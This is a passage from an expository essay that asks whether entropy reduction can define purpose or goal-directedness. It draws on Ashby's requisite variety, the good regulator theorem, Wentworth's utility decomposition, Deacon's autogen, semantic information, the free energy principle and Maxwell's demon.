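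The limit applies only to the total, so a single bit of information can remove more than one bit of entropy. In the table, the first bit the player sees removes an extra 0.09 bits of entropy and the fifth removes an extra 2.83. Information can also be useless. A player who sees the whole string and always enters its exact opposite has 5 bits of information and never gets a match, so the output remains completely random.

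### Measurement without purpose, and purpose without measurement

The repaired criterion fails in both directions. A driver who pulls the hand brake can bring a slow car to rest without knowing its speed. This is blind control, but stopping the car is plainly purposeful. The driver probably measured something else first, such as the distance to the kerb, but the theorem concerns the relation between the action and the variable whose entropy falls, which is the speed. A defender of the criterion can appeal to the other measurement only by redrawing the system to include the kerb.

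A marble that always rolls to the bottom of its bowl shows that using information is not enough for purpose either. If we treat the bowl as part of the marble's surroundings, there is no controller, and the whole entropy reduction belongs to the blind term. But we could instead call the bowl the controller and its sideways push the action. The push depends on where the marble is, so it has mutual information with the marble's position. A constant push would shift every marble by the same amount without changing their spread, so the blind term is about zero and the bowl counts as sighted. The theorem is correct under both descriptions and gives no basis for choosing between them.

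The weathering of rocks is a less contrived example. Warmth speeds up the chemical reactions by which rocks remove carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. This is negative feedback, and the rate of weathering depends on temperature much as a thermostat's switch does, but few people would say that rocks aim at a mild climate. Engineers rarely face this difficulty because somebody has built their sensor and motor as separate parts, with a target in mind.

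### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had reached a cruder limit in the 1950s by counting possibilities instead of measuring information. *Ashby Ch 11*, a rewrite of his 1956 chapter on this limit, begins with a two-player game on a table of letters. D, for disturbance, picks a row. R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

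| | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D picks row 1 | b | a | c |
| D picks row 2 | a | c | b |
| D picks row 3 | c | b | a |

R can always force outcome a by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If R could use only one column, all three letters would be possible outcomes, because every column contains each letter once. With two columns, R can reduce the outcomes to two letters but not to one. In any table where no column repeats a letter, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves.

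Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V stands for variety, E for the outcomes that matter to the system, and K for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety. Principia Cybernetica Web objects that buffering destroys it too, without requiring any variety in the regulator. Earplugs are buffers, and so is the insulation in a wall. K does much the same job in Ashby's law as the blind term does in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

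Ashby's law assumes that R can see the row. If D picked rows at random and R had to choose among all three columns without seeing the row, the uncertainty of the outcome would stay at 1.58 bits. Having many possible responses therefore helps a regulator only if it can match them to the disturbance, and I(X;A) measures how well it does so. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) relates the law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

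The law holds whichever letter R is trying to get. A player who always gets c removes as much variety as one who always gets a, even if a saves the patient and c kills them.

### The good regulator theorem

In their best-known joint paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant first judged regulation by whether it achieved a goal, then by entropy. They described a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture all vary, and regulation is good if the shot hits the bird regardless. They then listed two other ways of judging a regulator, by the average size of its errors and by the entropy of its outcomes, H(Z). They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The rest of their argument doesn't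 use the set of good outcomes.

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome that the two produce together. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy H(Z) gives only one response to each state, so R is a function of S. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If several responses lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random doesn't affect the entropy but makes the regulator more complicated, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

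Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator tosses a coin in one of them, so the outcome is z₁ five times in six and another outcome one time in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always makes the choice that leads to z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

The theorem's proof only gives a rule that assigns a response to each state, although its title suggests that a regulator needs an inner picture of what it regulates. "Always do nothing" is such a rule, and it qualifies as a model where inaction gives the most predictable results. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good regulator has to measure anything. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove instead that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task,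 an observer can interpret it as having a model.

Feedback scores rather poorly on Conant and Ashby's measure. When cold air blows on a cow, its skin senses the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood cools. A separate mechanism in the brain reacts only after the blood temperature has fallen. Conant and Ashby call this second kind of control primitive and inferior, since it needs an error before it can act and so can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. Yet this is the kind of control that the 1943 paper called feedback. A perfect regulator that worked entirely by anticipation would pass the entropy test but fail Worley's feedback test.

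An ordinary room thermostat also responds to error, since it measures the temperature of the room and not the weather outside. A reader of Harwood's post argued that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to thermostats. Others thought it could, if we treat each reading as the start of a new round.

### The thermostat that holds the wrong temperature

A thermostat can keep the entropy of a room's temperature low while holding the wrong temperature. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who imagined a thermostat that almost always keeps a room at 350 °F (177 °C). Nobody could live in the room, but its temperature has very little entropy, so the thermostat is an excellent regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure. It also uses information and corrects its errors by feedback, so requiring measurement as well as low entropy wouldn't reveal the problem.

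If the question is only whether this thermostat is purposeful, one could fairly reply that it does have a purpose, just a bad one. But entropy also fails to distinguish between trying and giving up. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth, imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish if nobody intervenes. If a cleaning service keeps them clean on nine days out of ten, the state of the streets has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the service stops work, the streets are dirty every day and the entropy is zero, so by this measure doing nothing is better regulation.

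Another commenter defended Conant and Ashby by saying that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, and that they never claimed low entropy was desirable. Wentworth argued that there is little restriction on which variable's entropy we minimise, so we could invent one that is more random the worse things get, for example by tossing more coins on days when the streets are dirty. Minimising the entropy of the coin tosses would then amount to keeping the streets clean. A later commenter worked through the algebra and found that this requires a correction that makes the value of an outcome depend on how probable it is. Even with the correction, the preference for clean streets comes from the rule for tossing coins, so whoever writes the rule must already know the goal.

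### Entropy plus a target

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, offers a more direct way to bring the goal back in. Suppose an agent assigns each outcome x a utility u(x), a number that is higher for outcomes it prefers. Its policy makes outcome x happen with probability p(x), and it tries to make the average utility Σ p(x) u(x) as high as possible. We can turn the utilities into a probability distribution M by setting

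M(x) = 2^u(x) / C,

where C is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then u(x) = log₂ M(x) + log₂ C. Since log₂ C is the same for every policy, making average utility as high as possible is equivalent to making −Σ p(x) log₂ M(x) as low as possible. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this quantity in two:

−Σ p log₂ M = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p/M) = H(p) + KL(p‖M).

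The first part is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from M and is zero only when they are identical. The total is the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome in a code designed for M. Wentworth's example is building a house. In a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a finished house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

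Suppose there are two outcomes, with u(right) = 3 and u(wrong) = 0. The weights 2^u are 8 and 1, so M gives "right" a probability of 8/9 and "wrong" 1/9.

| Policy | Average utility | H(p) | KL(p‖M) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2.7 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Always right | 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Being always wrong has the same entropy as being always right, and lower entropy than being right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that starts out always wrong and learns to be right nine times in ten has raised the entropy of its outcomes while getting closer to what it wants. Serving a goal therefore doesn't require lower Shannon entropy, even in a case this simple. The best policy does have zero entropy, since, as one commenter on the post noted, an agent that could bring about any outcome would always choose the best one.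 But few agents have that much control, and low entropy doesn't show whether an agent has reached its best outcome or its worst.

The entropy term's share is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but it changes the 90 per cent policy's divergence to 0.15 bits while the entropy stays at 0.47. Wentworth shows that we can even hold the entropy constant by describing the world in more detail. If an agent can let either a coin or a die decide something, we can assume that somebody always throws both, and include both results in the description. The entropy is then the same whichever the agent picks, so only the divergence distinguishes good choices from bad ones.

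The amount of entropy an agent removes also doesn't show which goal it has. Another commenter imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall of a hundred cubbyholes. One person wants the rocks along the bottom row, another along the top, and a third down the left side. If the rocks are identical and start in random holes, each person has to remove about 44 bits of uncertainty, even though the three goals conflict and filling the top row takes much more lifting. Commenters also noted that the neuroscientist Karl Friston represents preferences as a probability distribution in a very similar way in active inference, a theory of perception and action.

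The decomposition suits headphones better than the entropy criterion does. Turning on music adds entropy to the sound at the ear, but the headphones are still doing what the listener wants.

*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) uses a target distribution of this kind in a version of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Its first example is an agent that has to go out properly dressed for the weather when the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The agent can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. If its chance of success rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08. But a blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, which removes the full 1 bit, so the original theorem doesn't imply that the successful agent used any information about the weather. The new version measures success against the goal of going out suitably dressed. A blind agent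 achieves this at most half the time, and a 99 per cent success rate requires at least 0.92 bits of information about the rain.

The new theorem gives a lower limit of this kind based on the agent's distance to the target, though a correction term loosens it somewhat. An observer still has to supply the target. If the agent that stays at home only wanted to keep dry, it succeeded every time without needing to check the weather.

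## Self-repairing chemistry and foraging organisms: order that keeps a system going

Whether an agent that stays at home on a rainy day has succeeded depends on a target that somebody else supplies. Living things seem to have a built-in target, because some of what they do keeps them alive and some of it kills them. This suggests narrowing the entropy criterion to count only order that helps keep its producer going. A freezing pond would no longer meet the criterion, because freezing does nothing to preserve the pond, but a bacterium still would, because it needs its membrane to keep making membrane.

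### Terminal and target-directed processes

Almost every process eventually stops. A dropped ball comes to rest on the floor, two magnets pull together until they touch, and frozen food left on a table warms to room temperature. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, an anthropologist and a philosopher, call such processes terminal, meaning that they run until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum that outside conditions impose. The marble rolling to the bottom of its bowl is another example, however reliably it gets there.

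These endings can't all be goals. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that if a goal were simply the state a system ends up in, no agent could ever fail, and every organism's main goal would be to die.

A target-directed process stops before the terminal state, at a point that depends on conditions inside the system. Deacon and García-Valdecasas give the examples of lifting an object from the floor to a higher surface and putting on a coat to slow the loss of body heat. Both require work from a local source and change what would otherwise have happened. The work also benefits somebody, a condition that neither Worley nor the 1943 paper included.

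Convection cells and other self-organising patterns are still terminal on this account, even though they create order. Deacon and García-Valdecasas give three reasons. Such a pattern uses up the difference in temperature or concentration that drives it. Its form comes entirely from that difference and from the material, so it has no "self" that could be the source of anything. And it can't copy itself; it can only set the neighbouring material moving.

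Some of these reasons are better than others. Bacteria in a sealed flask of sugar also use up what drives them and then starve. Mules plainly have purposes, even though they can't reproduce. The most promising reason is the one about form, which is close to Kauffman's point about cells and pans of oil.

### The autogen

Deacon designed a hypothetical particle called the autogen to show how chemistry could become target-directed. The autogen resembles a virus but needs no host cell.

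Two catalysts, A and B, are in water that contains simpler molecules as raw material. Each catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes the other. If each catalyst molecule makes one molecule of the other kind every minute, one molecule of each becomes two of each after a minute and about a thousand of each after ten. Left to itself, this growth soon ends because the raw material runs low and the catalysts drift apart.

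Suppose that one of the reactions also releases a by-product, C, whose molecules fit together at fixed angles, as the proteins in a virus's coat do. Where there is enough C, its molecules assemble into a hollow shell. Shell-building would also stop on its own, since it uses up the C in the surrounding water, but the catalysts keep making more.

C is most concentrated where the catalysts are most active, so shells tend to close around them. A closed shell keeps A and B together and shuts out the raw material, so the reactions stop before they have used it all up. If heat or a knock later breaks the shell in water that contains raw material, A and B start making each other again, C builds up, and a new shell closes. If enough of the contents spill out, two shells may form instead of one.

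A shell that closes around only one kind of catalyst can't restart. If it traps n catalyst molecules at random from an equal mixture, the chance that it contains both kinds is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 50 per cent for two molecules, 94 per cent for five and 99.8 per cent for ten. An autogen that breaks in clean water is simply lost.

Each process therefore supplies what the other needs and stops it from running to completion. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that the closed shell is a target rather than a terminal state, and that reaching it is "of intrinsic value to the system that produces it". They don't think natural selection could explain this instead, because selection needs things that already reproduce, and reproduction takes organised work. García-Valdecasas (2021) says in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that it is also not enough to say that organisms produce their own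 parts, as the theory of autopoiesis does.

### Objections to the autogen

Nobody appears to have built an autogen. Researchers have simulated one with simplified particles, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, argue that the description is detailed enough for chemists to make one, and they consider this a proof of principle. Calling it that seems a little generous. Chemists have made molecules that catalyse each other's formation, and empty virus shells that assemble in a test tube, but an autogen needs one set of reactions that does both at compatible speeds.

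Self-repair alone is also less unusual than it sounds. An alum crystal that loses a corner will grow it back in a solution with enough dissolved alum. Unlike the crystal, the autogen makes the molecules that repair it. This difference does not depend on how the entropy changes.

Froese and colleagues object that the autogen does nothing until something breaks it. Under Swenson's law, systems dissipate energy as fast as possible, while the autogen shuts down altogether. Organisms instead adjust their rate as needed. Deacon has replied that he deliberately left out the ability to start an action to keep the model simple. A sealed autogen is perhaps best compared with a bacterial spore, which can lie dormant for years. But a spore has receptors that detect food and end its dormancy, whereas an autogen stays inactive until something happens to break it open. Froese and colleagues add that the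 autogen fails their participation criterion because ordinary chemistry fully explains what it does, although the torpedo fails that criterion too.

A more awkward problem for the entropy criterion is that repair may not lower entropy at all. Deacon and García-Valdecasas write that self-organising processes reduce local entropy, and they treat this as equivalent to adding constraints, meaning limits on how the parts can move. In water, however, adding constraints can accompany a rise in entropy. The coat protein of the tobacco mosaic virus absorbs heat as it assembles. At constant temperature and pressure, it can do this spontaneously only if the entropy of the protein and water together rises. It does rise, because the protein releases water molecules that were bound to it. If an autogen's shell behaved in the same way, closing it would constrain the shell molecules while raising the entropy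 inside and around the particle. Once closed, the autogen has reached its target, and there is no reason to expect its entropy to rise or fall.

### Viability and semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, keep entropy but move it to a different place in the definition. They ask how much of the information a system has about its surroundings helps to keep the system in existence. They measure existence by viability, which is the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's own states at some later time τ:

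V = −H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A system that is certain to be in one particular state has a viability of 0, and one that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has a viability of −10 bits. If the states are macrostates, the entropy inside each one counts too.

An organism can be alive in only a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could take. If its entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many arrangements that it is unlikely to be in one of those. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong state. A mouse frozen solid has less entropy than a live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a more direct measure, the probability that the system is in one of its viable states, but this requires a list of those states, and nobody can write one even for *E. coli*.

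To find out whether information matters, they compare the real world with one in which somebody has shuffled the matches between systems and surroundings. They describe three cases:

- Rocks lie in fields for a year. If we swap the rocks between fields at the start, about as many will have crumbled to dust by the end, so the information has almost no value.
- Hurricanes spend an hour over warm seas. If we move each one to a different warm sea under a cool atmosphere, it keeps going, so again the information has little value.
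- Birds that have hidden food live in a forest for a year. If we move each bird to a random place, it can't find its stores and is more likely to die, so its memory is valuable.

The value of the information is viability in the real world minus viability in the shuffled one. It can be negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its senses failed.

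Some of the mutual information between the system's states and those of its surroundings may be useless, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also shuffle it partially, by merging situations that the system could previously tell apart. Semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the system's viability.

### A search for food

They illustrate this with an agent in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows where the food is. It walks toward the food and eats once it is within one place. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

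The agent starts with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, it can eat immediately, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. It only has to distinguish "place 1", "the middle" and "place 5", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of those three possibilities is

2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂(5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits,

and this is the semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to survival.

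If we shuffle everything, the agent walks toward a random place. It still eats whenever the food is in one of the middle three places. When the food is at one end, it eats only if its random target is one of the two places on that side, which happens two times in five. Overall it eats 76 per cent of the time and otherwise starves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that this loses 22.1 bits of viability, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information the agent began with.

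Most of that 22.1 comes from how they modelled death, as a macrostate with very high entropy. Suppose, more simply, that there is one living state and that being dead covers 2ⁿ equally likely arrangements. The shuffled agent then has an entropy of

0.80 + 0.24n bits.

The 0.80 is the uncertainty about whether the agent is alive, and the rest is the uncertainty about which dead state it is in. If n is 90, the total is about 22 bits. If n is 0, there is only one way to be dead, so an agent that always starves has an entropy of zero, as does one that always eats. Both then have more viability than an agent that usually eats. The measure therefore gives sensible answers only when being dead is more disordered than being alive. This is usually true of animals, since corpses decay, but it isn't part of what makes finding food a purpose.

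The rock example also needs more care. Rock salt outcrops survive in deserts but dissolve in wet climates. Suppose half of all outcrops are salt and stand in deserts, and the other half are granite and stand in rainforests. The type of rock then carries 1 bit of information about the climate. If we shuffle the outcrops between the two climates, half the salt ends up in the rain and dissolves into a high-entropy brine. By the definition, salt and granite together have 1 bit of semantic information, even though neither uses it.

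Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure avoids this result by counting only the information a system picks up from its surroundings over time. They measure this with transfer entropy, the information that the surroundings add about the system's next state once its present state is known. Salt in a permanently dry desert picks up no information, but a bacterium that repeatedly senses sugar and steers toward it does, so it has what they call observed semantic information. They suggest that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, and that researchers could locate agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize it.

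### Simulated foragers

Later researchers have applied these definitions to more lifelike agents. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simulated a forager that moved in a straight line, burning fuel, until its sensor detected food. It then turned toward the food and collected it once it was close enough. The sensor's range was four times the distance at which the forager could collect food.

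They added noise to the sensor so that the forager's heading was off by a random angle. If the error can be anything up to a fraction η of a half-turn on either side, the sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits about the direction. A forager heading for food at the edge of its range still passes close enough to collect it if the error is at most arcsin(1/4), about 14.5 degrees. This gives η ≈ 0.08 and a threshold of about 3.6 bits.

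The simulations, with 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels, gave the same result. The forager's expected lifetime fell steeply below 3.6 bits, but extra precision above that level hardly lengthened it. The threshold was the same for foragers that wandered at random, searched only when hungry or varied their speed, because it depends only on the two distances.

A forager with no sense of direction still ran into some food. If it started with half a tank of fuel and found nothing, it would last half as long as a full tank does. At a speed of 20 units, the formula Sowinski and colleagues derived gives it 0.83 of a full tank's lifetime. At 50 units it finds food as fast as it burns it, so it can live more or less indefinitely without a working sensor. Semantic information is therefore partly a measure of scarcity. A cow in deep grass is still trying to eat, even though it needs almost no information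 to find its next mouthful.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, simulated a bacterium looking for food on a grid of 100 squares. The bacterium counts up to nine food items in its own square and the eight around it. If the count falls or is zero, it moves in a random direction; otherwise it keeps going straight. It starves after 20 steps without food, and the food source keeps moving.

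Brand and colleagues then limited how high the bacterium could count. When food was scarce, a bacterium that could count to three survived to step 200 almost as often as one that could count to nine, with a survival rate within 10 per cent of the maximum. When food was more plentiful, it had to count to four to do as well, because there was often so much food nearby that a lower limit hid any increase. So some of what the bacterium could sense was irrelevant to its survival, as with the agent in the row of five places.

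However, these two models no longer define viability in terms of entropy. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime, and Brand and colleagues used the proportion of simulated bacteria still alive. These are better measures of survival, and they don't assume that death is disordered. They also leave little of the case for the entropy criterion, because the models use entropy to measure information but not to define the goal.

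Researchers also disagree about who chooses the goal. Sowinski and colleagues write that viability comes from inside the system, unlike economists' utility functions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, more cautiously, accept that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend it by arguing that it applies to any physical system and that an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. So far most of the evidence comes from computer models, though *The Physics of Life* (2025) outlines an experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel through which liquid constantly passes.

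### The free energy principle and the dark room

Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, applies entropy to what an organism senses. According to his free energy principle, living things persist by keeping their sensory states within a narrow, familiar range. A fish, for example, senses water for nearly all its life and would not live long if it often sensed air.

In the mathematics, an organism has a model that gives each sensory state s a probability M(s). The surprise of a state is −log₂ M(s), so an unlikely state is more surprising. If the states actually occur with probabilities p(s), the average surprise is

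−Σ p(s) log₂ M(s),

and this can never be less than the entropy H(p). An organism that keeps its average surprise low therefore also keeps the entropy of its sensory states low.

Working out the surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of a sensation, which is usually impossible. Friston's organism instead reduces a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

F = −log₂ M(s) + KL(q‖M(causes | s)).

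Here q is the organism's current estimate of what caused the sensation, and the second term measures how far this estimate is from the one the model implies. F is the "free energy", a quantity of information that is not directly related to the Gibbs free energy of a chemical reaction. An organism can lower F by perceiving better, which improves q, or by acting, which changes s.

Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Nothing in the room would change, so the entropy of their sensations would be close to zero. In a 2012 paper with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston answered that a dark room is surprising to an animal if its model gives a low probability to being in one. Evolution has given most animals models in which they are usually fed and warm, so the hunger that comes from staying in the room would be surprising.

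Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "fed" and 0.1 to "hungry". If the animal stays in the room, it is always hungry, and if it forages, it is fed 90 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Entropy of sensations (bits) | Distance from the model (bits) | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the dark room | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Forages | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The reply works, but the dark room does better in the entropy column. As in Wentworth's decomposition, the difference comes from the target, which here is M.

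Critics also object that a theorist can explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable M. If an animal explores, the theorist can pick an M that makes novelty probable, and if it hides, one that makes quiet probable. This objection is fair when the only evidence for M is the behaviour itself. It is weaker for a variable like human body temperature, because physiologists can measure independently which temperatures the body defends. Friston and others have also developed a version of the theory in which an agent considers its future free energy. This gives the agent a reason to explore, because learning about its surroundings makes later surprises less likely.

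The free energy principle also seems to fit anything that lasts. It requires only that a system keep returning to a range of states and have a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket, through which its inside and outside influence each other. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, argued in 2018 that even two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam meet these conditions, because the swing of each can be read as a prediction of the other's. Friston has compared the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is also not tested directly, although experiments do test particular models built with it.

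This is a serious drawback in a definition of purpose, though it may be acceptable in a principle of physics, because few people think a pendulum clock is trying to predict its neighbour. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguished the clocks from organisms, whose models cover the future consequences of their actions. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on looking ahead, and the clocks keep the entropy of their states low without doing that.

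### Purposes other than survival

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. If we scrambled the bee's information about intruders, it would mostly become alarmed when there was nothing to sting, and it would live longer. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the bee's information therefore has negative value, like that of the mutant bacterium that swims away from food, even though the bee isn't making a mistake.

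One solution is to treat the colony as the system, since the sting helps the colony to survive. This choice makes biological sense because the workers are sterile or nearly so, and their genes survive through the queen's offspring. An evolutionary account of purpose leads to the same conclusion more directly, because it defines a trait's purpose as the effect for which past selection favoured it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert rejected such accounts because they wanted a measure that depends on what a system is doing now and that would also apply to a newly made artificial cell with no ancestors.

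A larger system is harder to find for a person who dies saving a stranger. We could choose the stranger's family, the town or humanity, and one of them will presumably have benefited. But if we choose the system after learning who benefited, we can explain any act that helps anybody by that system's survival.

Barandiaran and Rama still consider the survival of an individual, but in their view a person maintains a web of habits as well as a body. A habit sustains itself because each repetition makes the next one easier. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a large web of interdependent habits can amount to an identity. They imagine a party guest who likes ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. The guest looks for ginger ale in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, and then searches the kitchen for the glass. The guest doesn't need any of this to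 stay alive, but it matters to who the guest is. Each step serves a further goal, so a step can fail and the guest can try another route.

This explains hobbies, careers and loyalties much better than bodily survival does. Self-sacrifice is still hard to explain, because it ends the habits along with the body. A defender could say, as people sometimes do, that running away would have destroyed the rescuer's identity, but then the rescuer is being true to an identity rather than preserving it.

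Machines built to serve others raise the opposite problem, because they can work well without doing anything for themselves. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If we scrambled its readings, the patient might die, but the device would last about as long as before, so the information is valuable only to the patient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite this device as a case where information flowing out of a system, here the patient, helps keep that system alive. For a homing torpedo, information about its target has negative value, because the torpedo is more likely to remain intact if it can't find the target.

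Deacon and García-Valdecasas could accept this result, since they require a beneficiary but it need not be the machine. The purpose would then belong to the patient or the navy. But this view abandons the 1943 classification, in which the torpedo's purpose is built in, and implies that most of the machines on Worley's list have no purposes of their own.

Other researchers have changed the definition instead. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) no longer treats viability as central, because systems such as neural networks can carry meaningful information without depending on it to survive. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) counts information as semantic if a system needs it to survive or to "achieve its goal". This definition covers the artificial pancreas, but only if someone has already specified its goal.

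The free energy principle accounts for such machines most easily. An engineer can write a normal glucose level into the device's model as the expected reading, and the device will act to keep glucose at that level whether or not it gains anything. If the engineer enters a lethal level by mistake, the device will maintain that level just as steadily, like the thermostat that kept its room at 177 °C.

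## Maxwell's demon: who decides where the system ends

An artificial pancreas steadies a patient's blood glucose, so whether it lowers entropy "within the system" depends on whether the patient counts as part of the system. The same question arose about the methane escaping from a microbe's culture and the ocean under Earth's air. It is easiest to study in James Clerk Maxwell's 1867 thought experiment, because physicists can account for every bit of information in it.

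### A door between two chambers

Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches individual gas molecules and works a door between two chambers. Lord Kelvin later called it a demon. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber grows hot and the other cold. A simpler version sorts molecules by position. The demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the right and shuts it when one approaches from the left, until all the gas is on the left.

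Each molecule could have started in either chamber and ends up in one, so the gas loses 1 bit of entropy per molecule. For a mole of gas this is 6.02 × 10²³ bits, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. If the door moves without friction, nothing else seems to gain entropy, and the second law appears to fail.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in a box at temperature T. Somebody slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in, which is 1 bit of information. They then hang a weight from the partition so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition to the far end. The walls supply the energy as heat. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so doubling its volume yields

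W = kT ln(V / ½V) = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Repeating the cycle seems to turn heat into work indefinitely.

Szilard saw that the demon's information had to be counted somewhere in the entropy balance. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information unavoidably releases heat. Resetting a bit that might be 0 or 1 turns two possible states into one, so the lost entropy has to go elsewhere, as at least kT ln 2 of heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a demon that starts with a blank memory can, in principle, measure without increasing total entropy. But the memory fills up. A molecule on the left either started there or came through the door, and because the laws of physics are reversible, these two histories must leave different traces. The gas no longer shows which one happened, so the demon's memory must hold the record.

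For a mole of gas, the demon needs as much memory as 75 billion one-terabyte drives. Erasing that memory at 300 kelvin releases at least 1,730 joules of heat, which equals the minimum work needed to compress the gas to half its volume with a piston.

Physicists have since built such devices. *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) describes an engine in which an extra electron could sit on either of two metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin. A detector located the electron, and a changing voltage trapped it and then slowly released it. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 75 per cent of kT ln 2. Without the measurement, each cycle would have required about 1.55 kT ln 2 of work on average.

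The following year, Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues (2015), in *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator*, put the demon on the same chip as the electrons it controls, so they could measure the heat on both sides. Their demon is another small metal island. When an electron hops onto the main island, the demon's island becomes positively charged and holds it there. When the electron leaves, the demon's island becomes negatively charged and repels the next one. Electrons therefore need extra thermal energy for each hop, which cools the main circuit.

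The main circuit lost heat at about 6 attowatts (6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts), while the demon gave off about 19. At their temperatures, below a tenth of a kelvin, the circuit's entropy fell by 8 to 10 million bits a second and the demon's heat added about 36 million. When Koski and colleagues adjusted the demon so it could not respond, one end of the main circuit could still cool, but the circuit as a whole warmed up. By the entropy criterion, the main circuit is purposeful when considered alone, but the two circuits together are not.

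### The gas that seems to want to shrink

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that this dependence on the boundary is central to purpose. A football can start anywhere in a stadium and end up in the goal, and nucleotides scattered through a cell can end up in the order of one DNA strand. In both cases many initial states lead to few final ones, so entropy falls. Samengo holds that behaviour without such a fall would not be goal-directed.

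The essay then argues the converse, that if a system lowers its entropy, an observer can always name a goal for it, namely the small set of states in which it ends up. The observer first has to verify the reduction. For example, an observer can conclude that a car drives itself only after it reaches the same place from many starting points and in varying traffic. Lower entropy and goal-directed behaviour would then correspond one to one.

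Since the laws of physics are reversible, a system can lose information about its initial state only by passing it on to something else. Samengo illustrates this with the logical operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Edward Fredkin showed that a computer that dissipates nothing can still perform the operation if it has extra variables that start blank and end up holding the information missing from the result. The demon's memory likewise holds the information that the gas loses. A system that reaches its goal repeatedly therefore needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. Samengo calls this metabolism, in a broad sense that includes lifeless things.

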